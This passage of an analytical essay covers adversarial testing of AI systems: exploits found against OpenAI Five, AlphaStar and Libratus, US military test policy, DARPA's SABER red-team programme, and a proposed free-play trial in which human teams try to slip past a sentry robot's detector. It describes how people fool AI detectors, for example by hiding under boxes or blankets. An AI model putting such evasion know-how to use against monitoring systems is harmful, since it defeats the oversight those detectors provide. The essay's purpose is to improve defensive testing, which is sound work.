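OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. Berner, Brockman and colleagues point out in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that one match does not show how a system copes with the variety of human play. They opened the program to the public for four days to find out whether creative opponents could exploit it consistently.

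It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play had properly begun. Excluding those games, it won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, and the first human victory came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat.

ONE Esports reports that one team won ten games in a row by split-pushing, which means attacking in several places at once. If every team had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, a run of ten would be practically impossible. This team may simply have been very good, but it used the same strategy throughout, so it had probably found a real weakness. The program may have had this weakness for some time. After it lost to professional teams in August 2018, The Wire observed that its five characters seemed reluctant to split up, which would make attacks in several places hard to defend against.

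Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that nobody had found the kind of easy trick that defeats hand-programmed opponents. That is true as far as the public record goes, but four days of human play is a weak search, and KataGo's users missed the ring for years. OpenAI also trained a second program from scratch by the same method, and it beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. The second program presumably won by playing better, not by a trick, but its wins show that a 99.4% record against people is a poor guide to how a program would do against the toughest opponent it could face.

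The game was also smaller than usual because the program supported only 17 of the 117 characters. In an exhibition in August 2018, the audience deliberately picked bad characters for OpenAI Five, and it lost to a human team it had just beaten twice. Scharre notes that it kept to its familiar tactics, which did not suit the new characters. He reasonably counts this as brittleness, though a human team would also have suffered from the bad characters, and nobody tested a human team with them for comparison.

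He also counts the engineering work OpenAI had to do after each update to the game. This is less convincing, because a new item or action can change the size of the network's inputs or outputs, and engineers would then have to rework even a very adaptable network.

We can learn much less from the one loss by AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It won its first ten games against two professionals, then lost a live game to one of them, Grzegorz Komincz, who plays as MaNa. Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019) reports that DeepMind had replaced the program with a new version that had to move its view around the map as a person does. It had also practised for the equivalent of about 20 years of play, compared with 200 for the old version, according to GamesBeat. MaNa exploited some of its shortcomings. But the version,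 the view and the amount of training all changed at once, and he had five earlier games to learn from, so we can't tell from a single win which of these mattered.

The poker program Libratus is the best evidence that such weaknesses can be repaired. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading professionals and finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports. The game allows too many bet sizes to plan for them all, so Libratus had prepared for a limited selection. The professionals compared notes every day and looked for bets that it handled badly. Each night, its makers ran new calculations on the parts of the game where the professionals had found gaps.

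One of the players, Jimmy Chou, said during the match that each weakness they found "disappears the next day", according to Slashdot's *An AI Is Finally Trouncing The World's Best Poker Players*. Poker involves so much luck that some of those weaknesses may never have existed, but the scores fit his account. Libratus led by $693,531 after 56,732 hands, about $12 a hand, and gained about $17 a hand from then on. Tired opponents or better cards could also explain the rise.

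KataGo practised against examples of a trick and mostly learned those examples. Libratus's makers instead calculated a strategy for the missing part of the game that would work against any reply. A two-player game like this one has a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, and each overnight calculation brought the program closer to it. That is probably why the repairs lasted, at least for the length of the match. This method requires exact rules and a way to calculate the value of every outcome, and nobody has either for a field exercise with Marines.

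### From the game board to the field

In Go, an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and can't introduce a new kind of object as the Marines did with their box. Go should therefore be one of the easier settings in which to build a robust system, and Tseng and colleagues reasonably infer that robustness will be harder to achieve in more open ones.

The attacker has advantages in a game too, and they make the results look worse than what a real enemy could achieve. It can lose a million times and start again, while a human scout may be killed or captured the first time he fails. It also practises against an exact copy of the system it is attacking. An enemy could get a copy of a sentry robot by capturing one, stealing the software, or buying the same model if it is on sale. Without a copy, he would have to test his ideas on the robot in the field. Secrecy and frequent updates should therefore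 slow him down more than they would slow a researcher, although Pelrine's wins suggest that once somebody has found a trick, others can use it without a copy.

KataGo's developer also had complete records of lost games to turn into practice positions, whereas an army often has no record of the intruders its robot missed.

The results still support two predictions that an army could test. One is that a system with a strong record against ordinary opponents may still lose to a simple trick. Anyone who still has Falco could freeze it and train a simulated opponent only to beat it, under the original rules. If this opponent soon won most of its fights against Falco but lost to ordinary pilots, Falco would have the same kind of flaw as KataGo. Pilots could then study the recordings and try the trick themselves. If a large and varied search found no such opponent, that would be much better evidence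 of robustness than the 5–0 score.

The other prediction is that repair works better against known attacks than against new ones. To test it, developers would need two teams of attackers with equal budgets, one working against the original system and the other against the repaired one. Suppose the first team's attack succeeds 90% of the time before the repair and 5% after it, but the second team finds an attack that succeeds 80% of the time. The repair would then have blocked one attack and left most of the weakness in place. If the second team reached only 20%, the repair would have made the system considerably safer. Developers who reran only the original attack could not tell these cases apart, because it would succeed 5% of the time in both.

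## Putting a free human opponent into military tests

A test can show whether a repair has made a system safer only if people are free to look for new ways to trick it. US policy already calls for something similar for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires realistic tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

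### How far the rules go

A cardboard box is clearly a realistic and practicable countermeasure, and a tunnel under a temporary camp probably isn't. But the phrase "realistic and practicable" doesn't specify who plays the adversary, how many attempts they get, or how much confidence is sufficient. One programme manager could pay forty people to spend a week trying to beat the weapon, while another could have an engineer list six likely countermeasures and test each from a script. Both could claim to have followed the policy, even though nobody in the second trial adapts.

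The directive also has a large gap because it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but not unarmed platforms. The Squad X robot only had to detect people, so an unarmed production model would be exempt. Yet an intruder missed by a sentry robot is just as dangerous to a sleeping squad whether or not the robot is armed.

The gap makes more sense given the directive's main concern, that a weapon might attack something its operators did not intend. A robot that fails to detect people does not create that risk. Missed targets still matter under the directive, because an armed sentry that lets intruders past is not working as anticipated, but most of the directive's safeguards address unintended attacks.

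Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. A modified version needs a new review if its makers expect substantially different countermeasures from those the officials considered before. This is a good rule for an enemy who learns, but it applies only when somebody modifies the weapon. If the enemy finds a new way to counter an unmodified weapon, such as using blankets, monitoring has to detect it. The directive separately requires the armed services to arrange that monitoring.

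Outsiders cannot check how strictly the Pentagon applies any of this. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review or would do so. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether reviewers have sent any weapons back for lack of a serious opponent.

The Department of Defense manual of December 2024 covers more systems because it applies to AI-enabled equipment with or without weapons. Besides the independent test set and the tests of evasion, it requires testers to document unexpected outcomes and check whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Each programme must also plan how to monitor the system after delivery and list the measurements that testers will repeat as the threat changes. A team that followed these requirements would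 be much more likely to notice when intruders started using a new trick.

The manual does not itself call for human opponents who choose their own tactics. Its requirement to test evasion covers tricks such as two men hiding under a box, but a test team could meet it with prepared images, which cannot adapt to the detector as a person can. Test plans must satisfy Directive 3000.09 "when applicable", and it does not apply to an unarmed sentry. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature, so it would not cover a program trained the way Falco was.

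The Pentagon's guidebooks come closer to describing a thinking opponent, but they are only advice, so a programme manager who agrees with them but is short of money can still run a scripted test. The one on AI-enabled systems recommends sequential red-teaming. Its companion, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), lists adversarial testing among its recommended practices and gives it a section of two or three pages. It also warns that when testers cannot inspect how software works, they cannot know how it will perform in scenarios they haven't tried.

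### The rewrite ordered in 2026

As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, to issue a new version within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September. By early October there were no public reports of a new version, though the Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it.

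CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Yearly reviews could help, since a rule about countermeasures goes out of date as quickly as the countermeasures do. But they also give officials a chance each year to weaken the passage on adaptive adversaries. The memorandum does not mention that passage. It orders faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but it also requires rigorous testing, so officials could cite it to justify either weakening or strengthening the passage.

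The memorandum requires AI systems to be robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This definition favours free play, because testers can't measure robustness by having people walk from the gate to the wall as the designers expected. A new directive that used this definition and also covered unarmed sentries would close most of the gap.

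The White House also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI by 3 October, though these may be classified. It also ordered a plan for computing facilities that should include an AI test range if Congress provides the money. A range would be useful even if the government never released the results, because red teams need somewhere to work.

### SABER's red team

DARPA designed its SABER programme to show how an AI red team could work. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a briefing for bidders in March 2025, programme manager Bastian (2025) said that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist. By operational red-teaming, he meant attacks on a complete system in the setting where troops would use it. The Pentagon had no testing ground for it, no adequate tools and no guidelines for certifying the teams.

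SABER is meant to bring together people who can make physical disguises, compute adversarial examples, break into computers and interfere with radio signals. They attack two existing systems in separate exercises.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous drone with rotors |
| Sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar and a vegetation index | Optical, with thermal as an option |
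| Its task | Cross terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Attackers' task | Reduce its average speed | Make the mission fail |
| Where it can approach from | Predictable paths | Any direction |

The ground vehicle appears to be a RACER vehicle. A bidder called it that in a question published in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), and the agency did not correct this in its answer. The agency added that the attackers would have to consider several sensors, which makes the test harder and more realistic than an experiment with one camera.

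The attackers will have four levels of access, which DARPA calls white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box. In ordinary usage, a white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a gray-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker can only give it inputs and see its outputs. A hidden-box attacker lacks even that access. Comparing the four should show how much an enemy gains by stealing the software, which neither the Marines' game nor AlphaDogfight could show.

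Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments of about a week at the end of months one, three, six and nine. Between experiments, the attackers can study what failed and come back with something better. They will not have any "back-and-forth" with the team that runs the vehicle. DARPA did not directly answer a bidder who asked whether the attackers could watch a run and change their attack halfway through, as an enemy could in war.

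Bastian's formula for scoring the attackers counts speed and cost as well as damage:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the weights θ add up to one. A higher R means a more effective red team. Suppose a vehicle that normally averages 20 km/h slows to 12 km/h under attack, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal, R is 2. If the attackers then halve their preparation time, R rises by 20% to 2.4, although the vehicle goes no slower. That rise would meet the programme's target for the third event.

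Counting time and cost is useful because an attack that takes an afternoon is more dangerous than one that takes a year. But a commander deciding whether to send the vehicle out needs to see the three numbers separately.

The drone version of the formula seems to have a mistake. In Bastian's slides, P for the drone is its mission failure rate under attack divided by its normal success rate. If the drone normally succeeds 90% of the time, attackers who make 45% of its missions fail get a P of 0.5, and attackers who make 90% fail get a P of 1. Since a higher P lowers R, the more effective attackers would get a worse score. Dividing the success rate under attack by the normal success rate would fix this.

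Two features of SABER limit what it can show about people who hide. Neither exercise, as described, measures how well a machine finds them, though a reconnaissance mission might involve finding people. DARPA also told bidders to concentrate on weaknesses specific to AI. One of the slides shows camouflage and a decoy as possible attacks, so simple tricks seem to be allowed. But specialists hired for their skill with adversarial examples may not think first of something as simple as a tarpaulin, and RAND's researchers thought that cheap methods without AI would often work better.

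The teams behind the attacked systems will get feedback, but making those systems more robust is outside SABER's scope. If developers fix a weakness that SABER exposes, the programme may therefore never test whether the fix holds up against new attackers.

DARPA told bidders to plan for a start in early November 2025. On that schedule, the first exercise would end around the start of 2027 and the whole programme in late 2027. The public may learn little even then, because participants need secret-level clearances and DARPA must approve any publication. The intended users include the Pentagon's operational test office. If the aim is to improve official tests, reaching that office matters more than publication.

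### Freezing the system and finding opponents

A trial of a sentry robot could be much simpler than SABER. In a hypothetical trial, a robot guards a road junction, and each of twelve four-person teams gets ten attempts to touch it undetected. At 20 minutes per attempt, the 120 attempts would take 40 hours, or five working days.

The developers first record the robot's software version, its score threshold and which sensors are on, and they change nothing until the last attempt is over. If an engineer retrains the detector on Wednesday night, Monday's results no longer describe the robot being tested. The Pentagon's manual partly addresses this by requiring test plans to state whether anyone trains the models during the event.

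Next, the organisers need opponents who did not help to train the robot. People who helped may have learned what triggers it, but the training data also includes their walks and builds, which could make them unusually easy to detect. The organisers can include such people but should report their results separately.

The usual objection is that no red team is really like the enemy. That is true, and it cuts both ways, since a bored platoon may be less inventive than a real scout and a team of engineers much more so. Recruiting a variety of teams is the best remedy, and it also improves the statistics. Teammates share ideas, so their attempts tend to succeed or fail together. If ρ measures this similarity, from 0 for unrelated attempts to 1 for identical results, then *n* attempts in teams that make *m* attempts each are worth about

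n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a ρ of 0.2, the trial's 120 attempts are worth about 43. Giving each of the twelve teams 40 attempts instead of ten would raise this only to about 55. Doubling the number of teams would raise it to about 86, with half as many attempts in total.

Secrecy makes it harder to recruit a variety of opponents. Nearly everyone at a SABER event needs a clearance, and DARPA told one bidder that attacking on site would make it hard to use a scattered crowd of outsiders. But people don't need secret information to crawl under a blanket towards a robot. An army could let uncleared recruits play the opponents who know least, and share secret details only with cleared teams.

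What each team knows must be in the report, because the same result means different things for a stranger and for someone holding the source code. SABER's four levels would translate to a sentry robot roughly like this:

| Access | What the team gets before its first attempt |
|---|---|
| Hidden-box | A description of the robot's job |
| Black-box | A day to move about in front of the robot and see when it raises the alarm |
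| Gray-box | The same day, plus the list of sensors and some training footage |
| White-box | The software, its parameters and the threshold |

With three teams at each level of knowledge, the organisers could see roughly how much knowing the software helps a team get through. If the hidden-box teams succeed almost as often as the white-box teams, keeping the software secret adds little protection.

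Testers could also measure how easily a trick spreads. A team that has succeeded against the robot would write one page of instructions, and a team that has never faced it would try to follow them. Pelrine's wins against Go programs suggest that the new team could succeed. An army should find this out before an enemy teaches the trick to its soldiers.

### Rewards and safety rules

The opponents must want to win, and small rewards such as a day's leave should be enough. The penalty for getting caught needs more thought, because it changes which tactics people try. Suppose a team gains one point for each success and loses five for each detection. A tactic is then worth trying only if its chance of success is above five in six. A scout who may die if he fails reasons in a similar way. Without a penalty, people will try even tactics that are likely to fail, which is unrealistic but reveals many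 more tactics.

The organisers can do both in turn. For the first three days, teams lose no points, so they try whatever occurs to them. On the last two days, they lose five points for each detection, and the results show which tactics they trust when failure is penalised.

Free play also raises reasonable safety concerns, though less so for a stationary unarmed robot than for most systems. Testers can replace an armed sentry's ammunition with a recorder that logs when it would have fired. A moving vehicle is more dangerous because it might run over someone hiding in the grass to fool its detector. Testers can keep its speed low, put a driver at an emergency brake, or use dummies for the most dangerous approaches.

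These restrictions make the system look better than it is if a forbidden tactic would have worked. A safety officer should therefore record every tactic he refuses and why. If he refuses smoke grenades, the testers can state in the final report that the detection rate does not cover smoke. Engineers can then test smoke separately with dummies on a cable, which leaves out only human improvisation.

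### Recording the attempts, and repeating them

The robot's log cannot show what it missed, so the organisers need a separate record. Each intruder could carry a satellite tracker that the robot cannot access, and an overhead camera could film the junction. The robot stores its raw sensor data and the score for every image, including those that did not set off an alarm. The organisers also record abandoned attempts, because a tactic that only two teams out of ten manage to finish is a poor one, even if it works for both.

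Engineers can use these records to replay the trial at any threshold and see how many more false alarms would have come with each additional detection. The replay's figures are somewhat optimistic because intruders facing a more sensitive robot might have chosen different tactics.

Critics of free play object that its results don't repeat, because details such as the light or the way someone crawls under a blanket change each time. Luck can also make a bad tactic look excellent. If the teams invent 20 tactics that each succeed 30% of the time and try each one once, about six will succeed and so have a perfect record.

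The organisers can follow free play with scripted trials. Different people repeat each promising tactic, 20 times in total, in random order and mixed with people who walk up normally as a control. If a tactic works 15 times out of 20, its true success rate is probably between about 51% and 91%. That range is wide, but even at its low end the tactic works about half the time, so its success in free play was probably not a fluke. Kass recommends this kind of series of experiments.

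These repeats take extra time, since trying five tactics 20 times each adds 100 attempts. But they are easy to supervise, and testers could run several in an hour once everybody knows the route.

### Quiet hours and human guards

A robot that raised the alarm constantly would catch every intruder, so the trial must also count false alarms. It is best to count them when no one is attacking and the robot sees only ordinary activity, such as delivery vans, dogs and a man carrying a real box. By the rule of three, 24 quiet hours without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one per eight-hour watch. The robot can complete most of these hours overnight while the teams sleep, but some should be in daylight, when shadows and passers-by are different.

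Human guards provide the comparison, some watching the robot's video and others standing at the junction. If the guards and the robot face the same 120 approaches, the organisers can also see whether they miss the same ones. Here is one possible result:

| | Guard detects | Guard misses |
|---|---|---|
| Robot detects | 60 | 10 |
| Robot misses | 35 | 15 |

The guard catches 95 of the 120 intruders and the robot only 70, so the robot would be a poor replacement for the guard. But it catches ten that the guard misses, and together they detect 105, about 88%. Whether the extra detections justify the robot's price depends on the false alarms.

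A guard's performance varies much more than a robot's, so a fair comparison needs perhaps a dozen guards, tested at different hours of a watch. If only one guard is tested, the robot may win just because that guard was tired.

### Retraining and starting again

After the trial, the developers get the full log and retrain the robot. The organisers then repeat the old tactics to check whether the retraining worked, and bring in twelve new teams with the same time, money and levels of access as the first twelve. The old teams could also be useful, but they start with a month's experience, so a higher success rate might reflect their practice rather than poor retraining.

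A larger trial can detect smaller improvements. If the first teams got through 50% of the time and the true rate for new teams is 20%, about 39 independent attempts in each round give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Correcting for teammates raises that to about 110, which fits the invented trial. Detecting a fall from 10% to 7% with the same reliability would take about 1,350 independent attempts in each round, or nearly 3,800 with the same correction.

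No army will run 3,800 attempts for that. Free-play trials are affordable for finding large weaknesses, but once a robot lets only one intruder in ten through, scripted tests and simulation are probably a better use of the money. A few days with a dozen people will usually reveal a serious flaw in an early prototype.

The Marines' game cost less still, and it found something serious. Most of what it lacked was record-keeping.

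| Step | What is public about the Marines' game |
|---|---|
| Freeze the system | No sign that anyone changed it during the game, but the model and threshold are unknown |
| Recruit new opponents | Some or all of the Marines had probably helped to train it |
| State what they knew | Up to six days near the robot, though perhaps without seeing its detections |
| Reward success | Touching the robot undetected counted as a win, with no known penalty for getting caught |
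| Log every attempt | Three of the eight approaches are undescribed |
| Count false alarms | No figure |
| Compare with human guards | No comparison |
| Retrain and test with new opponents | A later experiment "exceeded expectations", with no score and no word on the opponents' freedom |

DARPA could have filled several of these gaps in an afternoon with just one more Marine to walk up normally, an empty box on a string, and a phone on a tripod to record every approach. Human guards and a second squad would have taken longer to arrange, and leaving them out was reasonable for a game added at the end of a week of data collection.

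### Delay, and who runs the tests

Even a short trial delays a system that troops may want now. If a post has no guard, deploying a robot that catches half the intruders is better than waiting three months for one that catches 80%. The Pentagon has started to make this argument formally. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September 2026 order on drone defences that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The order allows interim approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, and requires officials to use test results that another service has already accepted.

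Conditional interim approval is a sensible compromise for a sentry robot too. A unit could use the robot beside a human guard while the red team keeps testing it, and lose the approval if anyone finds an easy way past. The soldiers would also collect footage from a real post, which the developers need.

Reusing old results is riskier. It makes sense for electrical safety or radio interference, since a transmitter that was safe for one service will be safe for another. But a detection rate goes out of date sooner, because opponents may have changed their tactics since the test. The order limits reuse to commanders who face the same threat, which helps only if "the same threat" means opponents with the same knowledge and the same model of drone. Officials could set an expiry date for any score that depends on an opponent's behaviour and require a few days of new red-teaming to renew it.

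Someone also needs the staff and authority to insist on such tests. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must judge whether the autonomous weapons he oversees have passed realistic tests, "including potential adversary action". He approves the operational test plans of major programmes and of any others chosen for oversight. A cheap robot that an army buys in small batches may fall into neither group, and then the service that wants the robot also decides how hard to test it.

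That arrangement may become more common. In September 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is supposed to lead to a separate military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one office will probably handle the development and early testing of autonomous systems, and a joint task force will probably handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own operational test authority, though the final law may not include it.

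Letting the users run the tests has advantages, because they know what the enemy did last week and can supply typical soldiers and realistic opponents without months of negotiation. But a task force that has promised to deploy a thousand robots by spring has a strong reason to choose a red team that is easy to beat. The task force could still provide the range, the robots and the soldiers, while somebody with no stake in the delivery date picks the opponents, pays their rewards and keeps the log.
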